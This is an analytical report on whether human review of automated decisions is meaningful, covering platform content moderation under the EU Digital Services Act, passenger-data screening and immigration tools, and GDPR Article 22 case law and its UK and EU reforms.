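Meta's staff and management disagree about the results. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises Guardian interviews with employees, who said that the AI often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users found wrong removals harder to reverse. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, since a system that is much better than people at judging English-language scams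 and somewhat worse at judging Estonian satire could still make fewer mistakes on average.

### Figures under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain each restriction to the user, send a record of it to a public database, and publish regular reports. The Act allows automated moderation and sets no minimum number of moderators, as the European Commission (2025) told the European Parliament after TikTok changed its staffing.

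Facebook's figures show how much automation varies with the type of violation. They cover posts removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, before most of the changes at Meta.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
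| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 81% |

Spam accounts for much of the total, and without it the automated share falls from 81 to 66 percent. The woman's screenshot would probably fall under the violence and incitement category, where people took part in nearly nine in ten removals.

TikTok automates more. It removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. That leaves about 6.1 million removals involving a person, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators who spend seconds or even minutes on a post must review far more than 13 a day, so this figure omits most of their work. Nobody can calculate an override rate from the removal count because it excludes flagged posts that moderators decided to keep.

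The European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database* should help, because platforms must mark each decision as fully, partly or not automated. It lists 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms over six months in 2026, 43 percent of them fully automated. As Maynard points out, most entries are product listings that Google Shopping has removed, so the overall percentage is of little use for social media.

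The entries for individual platforms are also unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated, which roughly matched its report. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their reports described extensive automation. Pinterest marked 99 percent as partly automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X marked almost everything as manual, which the researchers consider implausible because it handled practically all the posts on the day users created them.

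The label "partly automated" should matter most here, because quasi-automated decisions would fall under it. But a platform can use it whether a moderator studies a flagged post or only clicks "confirm", and Pinterest's figures suggest that it may also cover decisions made without any human involvement.

### The rule on complaints

The Act is stricter once a user complains. Article 20 requires a platform to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Software alone may therefore remove the woman's screenshot but not reject her complaint.

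This protection matters even if the software is accurate. Facebook reported to the EU that 96 percent of the violations its classifiers identify are real. If that rate held for the 19.3 million automatic removals in the first half of 2025, about 770,000 of them were wrong.

The rule leaves room for quasi-automation. If a program recommended rejecting the complaint and an employee agreed after five seconds, that would arguably satisfy the words "not solely". "Supervision" might even allow one person to oversee thousands of complaints without opening each post. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook*, argues that the EU's requirements on human involvement should be read in the light of human rights, which would favour a stricter interpretation.

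An appeal reviewer passes the test only if they see the post in context and the user's explanation, and have the time and authority to reverse the first decision. Platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed against, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Appeals clearly change outcomes, but it is unclear from this figure whether people made the reversals. A platform could run the posts through a better program and have an employee approve the new results in bulk.

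Cost is a weak excuse for doing so. Spending two minutes on each of the 165 million appeals would take 5.5 million hours over two years, the work of about 1,700 full-time employees across all platforms. TikTok alone has more than twice as many moderators for the EU.

Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. The 52 percent figure does not measure how often appeal reviewers are wrong, because users choose which disputes to bring and do not have to complain to the platform first.

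One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platforms in 65 percent of cases about removals for restricted goods and services, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In most disputes over suspended accounts, it could not review the decision independently because the platforms did not supply the content. A platform that cannot give an outside reviewer the content should have to show that its own reviewer saw it.

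The European Commission has also made a preliminary finding that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions do not comply with the Act, according to Slaughter and May.

### Where moderators have real influence

Wagner underrates some of the moderators' work. Facebook's low rates of automation for bullying and threats suggest its software could not settle many of these cases, because the meaning depended on who was speaking to whom. Meta also says reviewers get in-depth training and often specialise in a policy area or region. They may have tools that highlight slurs and explain local terms, although highlighting a word can also steer a hurried reviewer towards removing the post.

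Reviewers have more obvious influence over legal notices, in which a user claims that a post is illegal. Facebook reviews all of these manually except duplicates, to which it applies the first decision. In the first half of 2025, it received about 654,000 notices from users and removed or restricted content in response to 19 percent of them, so reviewers evidently did not simply accept users' claims. However, these figures cannot show how reviewers would treat a recommendation from software.

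A moderator's decision can also affect many other posts. Once a moderator identifies a video as terrorist propaganda, the matching program can remove thousands of copies, and developers can use the decision as a labelled example to train a classifier. In this respect moderators resemble the designers of a benefits system more than its clerks. But influencing later posts does not replace reviewing them. A journalist who includes ten seconds of the video in a news report has a different case from the original uploader, and the moderator who labelled the original never considered the journalist's case.

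### Which queues look quasi-automated

The evidence supports different answers for different queues, even within one company.

| Queue | Who or what decides | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and close copies of banned posts | Software, usually without review | Automated |
| Posts that software demotes or takes out of the queue as harmless | Software | Automated, and the people affected may never know |
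| AI-flagged posts that a moderator confirms within seconds | Software proposes and a moderator answers | Probably quasi-automated if moderators seldom reject a flag |
| Suspected bullying and threats | A moderator, in most Facebook removals | Probably substantive if the moderator can read the surrounding conversation |
| Legal notices on Facebook | A reviewer | Probably substantive |
| Appeals | Staff must supervise the decision | Unproven, despite the high reversal rate |

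AI-flagged posts are the hardest to classify from outside the platform. Platforms that already score their moderators' accuracy should have much of the evidence an investigator needs, but the score is misleading if the software's flag counts as the correct answer. A moderator who agrees with every flag, including the wrong ones, could then get a perfect score.

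## Applying the test to border and immigration officials

Wagner's remaining case of quasi-automation concerns police officers who search air passengers because software flagged them. Unlike a moderator's wrongful removal of a post, a search or a night in detention cannot be undone. Immigration officials who handle visas and deportations now work with similar software, and their mistakes can be just as serious.

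### From the booking to the border

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record with details such as the itinerary, the payment method, the luggage and the travel agency. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a national office called a Passenger Information Unit. The records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to the European Commission's review of the directive (2020).

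The unit's software checks each record against police databases of wanted people and objects. It can also check the record against risk criteria, which are combinations of facts that officials associate with terrorism or serious crime. For example, a passenger may have used a travel agency known to serve traffickers, chosen a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would, or packed too much for a short stay. Officials call a match of either kind a hit. An employee of the unit must review it before passing it to the police or customs.

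The information an airport officer receives depends on the type of hit. A database hit comes with an instruction from whoever entered the alert, such as to arrest the person or watch them discreetly. The officer has to establish that the traveller is the person in the database. In Germany in 2025, the most common measure against people after such hits was a targeted check, with 5,408 cases, while 1,556 involved arrest alerts. These figures come from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to parliamentary questions.

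When a passenger matches only the risk criteria, nobody has decided anything about them beforehand. The hit means their trip resembles those of past offenders, so the reviewer's judgement matters more. The European Commission describes one case in which the criteria suggested that a passenger might be going to a terrorist training camp. An analysis of the passenger's earlier trips then showed that they had been there many times and had tried to hide the destination.

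### Why Wagner regards the search as automated

Wagner describes software that estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a certain group of criminals, sometimes using social media data that the police have bought. Officers choose the probability at which they check someone. In theory they can ignore a result, but Wagner doubts that they can in practice.

One reason is that guards have little time. According to Frontex, the EU's border agency, a border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that guards get much longer to assess the software's output.

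The other reason for the police to insist on every search is that they use the results to calibrate the system, so they need to know about searches that find nothing as well as those that succeed. If the software picks out 100 passengers, six of whom are carrying drugs, and officers search them all, they learn that the software is right 6 percent of the time. If they instead let 40 harmless-looking passengers go and find all six smugglers among the other 60, the software appears to be right 10 percent of the time.

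Wagner argues that if officers must search everyone the software selects, the software has in effect made the decision, even though the officers carry it out and are personally liable for mistakes. Some officers can later adjust the software based on what works, which gives them some influence over future searches but none over the current one.

The evidence for this argument is thin. Wagner's claim that officers follow every lead rests on conversations with people who know the work, and he doesn't report how often officers ignored one. The 12-second figure comes from a 2014 publication and describes ordinary border checks, so it may not apply to a flagged passenger, whom an officer can take aside. Calibration gives the police a motive to require every search but doesn't prove that they do. Wagner also leaves open whether the law obliges an officer to investigate a hit, and he omits the employee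 who reviews the hit before the plane lands.

### What the EU Court of Justice required

That employee became central when the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) decided *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a challenge to Belgium's passenger-data law by the human rights organisation of that name. The court upheld the EU directive but interpreted it narrowly. It accepted that the software makes many mistakes, and held that the system's suitability essentially depends on people checking the results properly.

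A Passenger Information Unit must have a person review every hit individually. It may not pass on a hit if the reviewer finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if there is reason to believe that the software's results are discriminatory. Police and customs may not take a decision that significantly affects someone based only on the automated result. If the reviewer and the software disagree, police and customs must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

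The court also wanted the reviews to be consistent. Member states must ensure that reviewers have clear, objective criteria for judging whether a hit concerns someone who may really be involved in a crime, and whether the software treated people equally. The units must document their reviews and have enough staff to do them. These duties cover several of Wagner's criteria, particularly support and agency, but they concern the reviewer in the unit. The judgment does not give the officer at the airport a right to ignore a hit that the unit has confirmed.

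The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which the court took to exclude self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Its reasoning applies directly to quasi-automation, because if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to check and the passenger has little to challenge in court. In Lighthouse Reports' *Computer says no fly*, the chief data scientist of a company that sells traveller-screening software says that how the software makes a decision "is kind of a mystery". Someone reviewing that program's hits would lack essential information, however much time they had.

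The wording seems to allow a model trained on past data and fixed before officials approved it. But such a model can be just as opaque, so the court's reasoning would count against it unless reviewers could see what produced each hit.

Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court. The authorities do not have to disclose the criteria at that stage. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

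National practice may still not comply with the judgment. Nearly three years after the ruling, the EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) called on national legislatures to amend their laws as soon as possible.

### How many hits a reviewer must reject

According to the judgment, reviewers found that at least five out of six people whom the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. At that rate, a reviewer with 60 hits would have to reject at least 50.

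The European Commission's statistics give similar results. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59 percent of all passengers, and the units passed on hits for 0.11 percent of all passengers, so reviewers rejected 81 percent of the hits. The 2018 figures, 0.25 and 0.04 percent, imply that they rejected 84 percent. At the 2019 rates, a plane with 170 passengers would produce one hit on average, and the units would pass on a hit from about one such plane in five.

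These override rates are far higher than the Polish employment counsellors' 0.58 percent. The reviewers clearly influence who comes to the attention of the police, so their role is more than a formality.

The figures are less useful for judging the quality of the reviews. The court called a hit incorrect if a reviewer had rejected it, so the number of errors that reviewers missed is unknown. If only five in 100 hits concern someone involved in a crime, a unit that passes on 19 of those 100 sends at least 14 innocent people to the police. Reviewers who reject four out of five hits may also start to reject real matches by habit, which a seeded-error test could reveal.

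More recent figures from the Deutscher Bundestag show that Germany's software produced 242,427 cases from databases and 4,615 from risk criteria in 2025. The unit reviewed all of them and passed on 100,406, rejecting 59 percent. The 2024 rejection rate was similar, at 58 percent, calculated from figures in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

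The overall rejection rate is almost no guide to how reviewers handled the hits that need most judgement, those from risk criteria, because these made up less than 2 percent of the cases. If reviewers had forwarded every risk-criteria hit, they would have rejected 60.5 percent of the database cases, and if they had forwarded none, 58.6 percent. An investigator should ask for separate rejection rates for the two kinds of hit.

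Time seems less of a problem for these reviewers than for border guards. The German unit has 100 posts. If each employee worked 220 days a year, 7.5 hours a day, and only reviewed hits, they would have about 40 minutes for each case. They also have other work, including 7,120 requests in 2025 to search stored records, but even if they spent only a quarter of their time on hits, they would have about ten minutes per case, or 50 times Frontex's 12 seconds.

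The agencies that receive the hits also help to choose the criteria. In October 2025 Germany was using 83 sets of risk criteria, of which 53 came from the federal police, 27 from customs and three from the federal criminal police. So a border officer who cannot refuse a search may work for the agency that asked for the rule that led to it.

### The Home Office tool for enforcement cases

The British Home Office, which handles immigration, uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Training materials for officials mention recommendations about deportation, the conditions of immigration bail and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay there.

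The campaign group Privacy International found that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, which it argues pushes them towards acceptance. In August 2025 the group complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool used for electronic monitoring. According to its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review, and don't receive enough information to challenge them.

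In evidence to the ICO, the Home Office described a more modest tool, which applies "business rules" that include or exclude certain conditions and recommend which immigration action officials could consider next. The aim is to save staff from searching for the next record, so they have more time for casework.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because the importance of accepting a recommendation depends on what happens next. If acceptance only sends the file to a caseworker who reads it and decides independently, IPIC mainly sorts the queue. But if acceptance leads straight to stricter bail conditions, the official has decided the case with a click. An investigator should follow some accepted recommendations to their outcome and note who opened the file next.

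The unequal paperwork is a problem in either case, as it was for the Polish counsellors. The Home Office could reasonably say that it needs officials' reasons for rejecting recommendations in order to correct bad rules, but it could ask for a short reason for every answer, or for a random sample of acceptances. It would also learn why officials accept recommendations, which is more useful to know if the tool is making mistakes that nobody notices.

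Outsiders cannot easily test the rules. The ICO (2024) decided in November that the Home Office could withhold parts of them under an exemption that protects immigration controls. The Home Office could still publish how often officials reject each type of recommendation, since those figures would not reveal the rules.

### Canada's sorting of visa applications

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, lets software find some visa applicants eligible but not refuse applications. It began using data analysis in 2018 to sort online visitor-visa applications from China and India, and in January 2022 it added a model for all other countries, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*.

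The software identifies routine applications, including some from people Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. It can approve these applicants' eligibility, meaning they meet the requirements for the visa. An officer then checks whether they are admissible, for instance whether a criminal record bars them, and makes the final decision. The software sorts the remaining applications by complexity, and an officer assesses them in full.

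The government says that people remain in charge. In a notice, IRCC (2022) promises that only an officer can refuse an application and that the system never refuses or recommends refusing one. This protects applicants, because an officer who wants to refuse cannot simply confirm the software's proposal. The notice also corrects the impression that the software alone grants the visas it classifies as low-risk.

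For routine applications, however, the officer may have no part in deciding eligibility. This does not directly harm the applicant, who has received a favourable answer. An investigator should find out whether officers can reopen the question of eligibility, and how often they do, before describing the whole decision as human.

The sorting could also affect applicants whom the software does not approve. Suppose officers would refuse 300 of 1,000 applications without the software. The software approves the eligibility of 400, including ten that officers would have refused. The remaining 600 include the other 290 that officers would have refused, so the proportion in this group is 48 percent, compared with 30 percent of all applications. An officer who knows that the software did not approve a file therefore has some reason to be suspicious of it, even though the software made no recommendation.

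From 2015 to 2020, the British Home Office used a program that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and the level determined how closely officials examined each application. IRCC could measure any similar effect of its own sorting by hiding the result from officers in a random share of cases and comparing refusal rates with those in the other cases.

The effect is hard for applicants to notice. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a University of Toronto study that compared the department's assessment of the system with thousands of posts in online immigration forums. Applicants who had been refused or had waited for months often could not tell whether software had sorted their application.

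### ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System, or ETIAS, will require visitors who don't need a visa for the EU to obtain permission online before they travel. Under the 2018 regulation that created it, software compares each application with several databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If the software finds no match, it grants permission without human involvement.

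If there is a match, staff at a central unit run by Frontex check whether it concerns the applicant. If they confirm the match or still have doubts, the application goes to an official in a member state, who decides whether to grant permission. The official must assess the person individually and may not refuse automatically because of a risk indicator. Even a careful central check may not review the whole case, since its purpose is to compare the applicant's details with the match.

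ETIAS had not started as of May 2026, according to Skylar (2026). If it has started since then, an investigator should request the refusal rate for each type of match in each country. Large differences between countries for similar matches would suggest that national officials have real influence, though not that they use it well.

### How each role scores

In the table, a good sign suggests substantive involvement, and a warning sign suggests nominal involvement. "Unknown" means that assessing the criterion requires evidence from inside the agency.

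| Criterion | Reviewer in a passenger unit | Officer at the airport | Home Office official | Canadian visa officer | National ETIAS official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Good sign in Germany | Warning sign if the 12 seconds apply | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qualification | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Liability | Unknown | Warning sign, according to Wagner | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
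| Support | Good on paper, because reviewers must have clear criteria | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adaptation | Good on paper, because units must revise the risk criteria regularly | Warning sign if searches serve to calibrate the system | Warning sign, because rejection takes more work | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access to information | Good on paper, because opaque self-learning systems are excluded | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
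| Agency | Good sign, because reviewers reject most hits | Warning sign, but the evidence is anecdotal | Can reject, but how often is unknown | Good sign for refusals; unclear for routine eligibility | Good on paper |

The airport officer scores worst, but this does not make every search quasi-automated. If a reviewer in the passenger unit studied the hit and had good reason to pass it on, a person made the important decision before the officer was involved. The search fits Wagner's description if the reviewer also confirmed the hit without examining it. An investigator therefore needs the unit's record of the review as well as the officer's account of the search.

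## Data protection rules that depend on whether a human took part

Several laws give people extra rights when a program alone decides their case. The main one in the EU is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies and most public agencies. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A tax assessment has legal effects. The regulation's example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, although the wording suggests a right that people have to claim.

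Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on the last. People must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation must also tell them that the decision is automated and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

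These special restrictions do not apply if a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, which creates the incentive for quasi-automation that Wagner described. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. Spending ten seconds confirming each one would take an official about 278 hours, or two months' work. Ten-minute checks would take about 16,700 hours, the work of ten people for a year. If ten-second checks legally counted as meaningful participation, the agency could avoid the restrictions with very little work.

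It also matters when the human takes part. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide to British law for public bodies, distinguishes human review that determines whether a decision is solely automated from human review that the organisation owes the person as a duty. An official who looks at a refusal only after the claimant complains may fulfil that duty, but the original refusal was still automated.

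### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman known in court as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked to see her data and have some of it erased. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

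If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get a full explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to give her one and a lender generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that Article 22 applies to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. Calculating a score can itself be a decision, and SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and banks refused a loan in almost all cases when it was low. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore prohibited unless an exception applied. The case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided one, according to the law firm Michalsons.

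The same split is common in government, where a vendor or another agency may produce a score and an official signs the decision. But the ruling depends on how the recipient uses the score. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks did (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In another case, somebody would have to establish how the recipient used the score.

As with override rates, the overall rate at which a bank follows a score can hide how often a low score leads to refusal. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with low scores. It refuses 195 of those 200, and 300 of the other 800 because the applicants earn too little. The bank has followed the score in only 695 cases, or 69.5 percent, but a low score led to refusal 97.5 percent of the time.

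A bank could also try to escape the ruling by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random. This would lower the rate without adding real review, so the investigator needs to know why the bank made those exceptions.

### Uber, Ola and what the reviewers did

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in lawsuits that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some of the drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. It argued that its employees had reviewed these cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about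 them.

The rulings also clarified which effects are significant. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the court considered whether automated profiling affected how much work drivers received, and so their income. It also considered accusations that could lead to a driver losing a taxi licence. Repeated small decisions counted for more because each one affected the driver's earnings. The authority infers that even a favourable decision can fall under Article 22, since the test is whether that kind of decision could affect people significantly.

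SCHUFA could not rely on a human at another organisation. Uber had its own reviewers but needed evidence of what they contributed. A procedure that mentions "manual review" will therefore not be enough if an agency cannot describe the review of the case in dispute.

### Dun and Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, but the firm invoked trade secrecy.

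The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The firm might help by saying how different data would have changed the result. If the firm considers some of the information secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

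In its advice, the Dutch authority adopts a practical test that the court's adviser had proposed. The explanation should let people check that their data are correct and that there is a verifiable link between the method and the result. For example, a claimant who learns that the program refused her because it counted two jobs can show that one of them ended in March.

The right to an explanation protects people when an organisation admits that it automated a decision about them. It also gives organisations more reason to say that a human decided, particularly companies that want to keep their methods secret. The right therefore works best when courts also examine the human's role.

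### The Dutch dispute over risk selection

Agencies often use software to choose whose application or tax return an official should check. The official may check it thoroughly, but the applicant or taxpayer would not have been checked without the software. Dutch lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 covers this use of software to select people.

Dutch law lets agencies automate decisions in general, but this exception excludes decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. The Dutch authority gives the example of a program that selects everyone above a certain amount. The program is only applying the law if a statute sets a different rate above that amount, but it is profiling people if the agency assumes that those above the amount often make mistakes.

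After the SCHUFA ruling, the law firm that advises the Dutch state concluded in March 2024 that using profiling to select someone for extra checks was probably a prohibited decision. According to Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, this alarmed the government because no sector had a specific law allowing it, so all risk profiling by Dutch agencies might have been illegal.

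In October 2024 the data protection authority came to a much more convenient conclusion for the government. It advised that agencies could select people automatically without a specific law on five conditions:

1. The agency has investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination in advance.
2. It periodically checks whether discrimination occurs anyway.
3. Consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention.
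4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
5. The person can find out about the selection.

On this view, answering a few more questions or undergoing an ordinary check that an applicant could expect is not a significant effect, but an unannounced home visit that follows automatically from a risk score may be. Lasting or recurring effects also count, such as when an agency shares the label "high risk" with others or when one selection leads to intensive checks every year.

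The authority applied this to income tax. If the software selects a return, an official checks whether the suspicion is justified, so the resulting assessment is not solely automated. If the software doesn't select it, the computer issues the assessment without human involvement. Profiling helps to sort the return, but the amount of tax depends on the facts in it, so the general Dutch exception applies. The authority added that the official must know how the selection rule works. Otherwise the manual check may not count as meaningful.

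#### Çapkurt's criticism

Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University, argues that the advice mixes up different questions. Preventing discrimination and informing people are important duties, but they do not determine whether a decision is solely automated. That depends on whether the official considered anything besides the score, and Article 22 sets no requirement for how much the official must know. If a score alone determines who is investigated, Çapkurt thinks that choice probably falls under Article 22, even though every applicant must expect some checks.

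The two approaches can give different results. Suppose an official fully understands a fraud model but orders a home visit for everyone it flags. The official meets the authority's knowledge requirement, but the model's flags still determine who gets a visit. Another official does not know how the model works, but reads the whole file and cancels half of the visits. That official influences the outcome without meeting the requirement. Çapkurt's test fits both cases better, but knowledge is still useful evidence, because it is hard to check a suspicion without knowing what caused it.

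Çapkurt's examples support this. In Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, employees went through a checklist of six questions before sending a flagged applicant to an investigator, and they could see the three most important data points behind the flag. Çapkurt concludes that the score probably did not determine the decision.

The Dutch benefits office used another risk model until 2020. Officials knew that the model had rated an application high-risk but not why. Some told researchers that they might have searched especially hard for evidence confirming the score. In one set of joint investigations, the office put forward 561 suspicious addresses, 56 of them only because of the score. Its records were too poor to establish how the scores had affected individuals, so nobody can now say how often Article 22 applied.

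A further objection is that the authority overlooked the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Interference with that right needs a legal basis, and the more serious the interference, the more precise that basis must be. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that combined government data to find possible fraud, partly because the law did not say which facts justified treating someone as a higher risk. Relying on the right to private life does not require proof of what an official did with a score. It can also help citizens more in court than relying on the GDPR, because Dutch judges usually exclude evidence obtained by violating a fundamental right, but not necessarily evidence obtained by breaching the GDPR.

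#### The government's reply and the tax office's figures

In its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid denied that the advice was weaker than the SCHUFA ruling. It argued that under both, human involvement is not enough if the outcome depends mainly on an automated assessment.

Ministers conceded more in July 2025, in answers that parliament published as *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025). They found it understandable that the five conditions did not fully match Article 22, because the authority had written them for selections that the article does not cover. They accepted that any interference with private life needs a basis in law, and that it was not yet settled what makes human intervention meaningful. As far as they knew, agencies used risk selection only to decide whether to take action, and consequences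 followed only after meaningful human intervention. They refused parliament's request to publish a list of all profiling algorithms but promised to put high-impact algorithms in a public register.

Five weeks later the authority published figures that make the ministers' assurance hard to accept. *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) reports that the Dutch tax administration was using more than 100 selection tools. The administration reported human involvement for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15 percent. For some others it did not know. The 15 percent may have been legal, because a selection without significant effects needs no human. But the authority also told the tax administration to find out whether the human involvement it had reported was meaningful, which nobody had yet established.

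Çapkurt is right that the government should have made the inventory first. The government used the advice to argue that the tools were outside Article 22, but the advice supports that conclusion only if officials really review the selections.

### The United Kingdom's different course

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling.

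The main change is that organisations no longer need one of the old exceptions for most automated decisions. They must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

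Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data. An agency that uses medical records to decide disability claims cannot fully automate a significant decision unless the claimant explicitly consents, or the law requires or authorises the decision and there is a substantial public interest. The agency therefore still has a strong reason to claim that a human took part.

Ministers can also make regulations, if Parliament approves, stating that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to exclude ten-second confirmations from what counts as meaningful involvement, or to declare a weak form of review sufficient.

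The ICO's draft guidance may leave another gap. It says that software makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a simple rule a human has set, and gives the example of a shop's system that rejects a type of payment card. A benefits agency might argue that its software likewise only applies the statute. That would be a poor reading for complicated schemes, since the guidance lists refusing a benefit as a decision with legal effects, and a program can misapply a rule to someone's data. The final guidance should make clearer which rules count as simple.

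Police and intelligence services have their own versions of these rules. The police rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) cover only decisions with adverse effects. The police can leave out the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as avoiding harm to an investigation, if a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

For the intelligence services, the 2025 act treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The act therefore comes close to accepting nominal human involvement, since a decision could fall outside that definition merely because an officer has a "reject" button, even if nobody ever presses it.

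### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission also wants to change Article 22, though less radically. Its proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that would amend several digital laws to reduce businesses' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The revised article would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting with a right not to be subject to them, and would state that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

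That would help a bank more than a benefits office, because a bank could rely on the contract exception without explaining why its employees could not assess the loan. A benefits office seldom has a contract with claimants, so it would still need a law that authorises the automation.

The proposal is not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, so the wording may still change. Until a new version takes effect, agencies must follow the existing Article 22.

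### How much an organisation gains by pretending

The agency with 100,000 decisions a year shows why the rules create different incentives. If an hour of an official's time costs 40 euros, ten-minute checks cost about 667,000 euros a year and ten-second confirmations about 11,000. If no exception to Article 22 applies, the agency must pay for the real checks or stop using the program to decide. It would save about 656,000 euros a year by passing off the ten-second confirmations as real checks.

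Under the UK's general rule, the agency can automate decisions openly. Suppose it spends 50,000 euros on informing people, and 5 percent of them ask for a ten-minute review. Those reviews cost another 33,000 euros. Pretending that a human took part then saves only about 72,000 euros compared with automating openly. An EU agency has a similarly small incentive to pretend if a law authorises its automated decisions. The incentive is greatest where no such law exists, as with Dutch risk profiling.

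| Rule | What a successful pretence avoids | What makes pretending harder |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | A prohibition, or the safeguards that come with an exception | The human's part must be meaningful |
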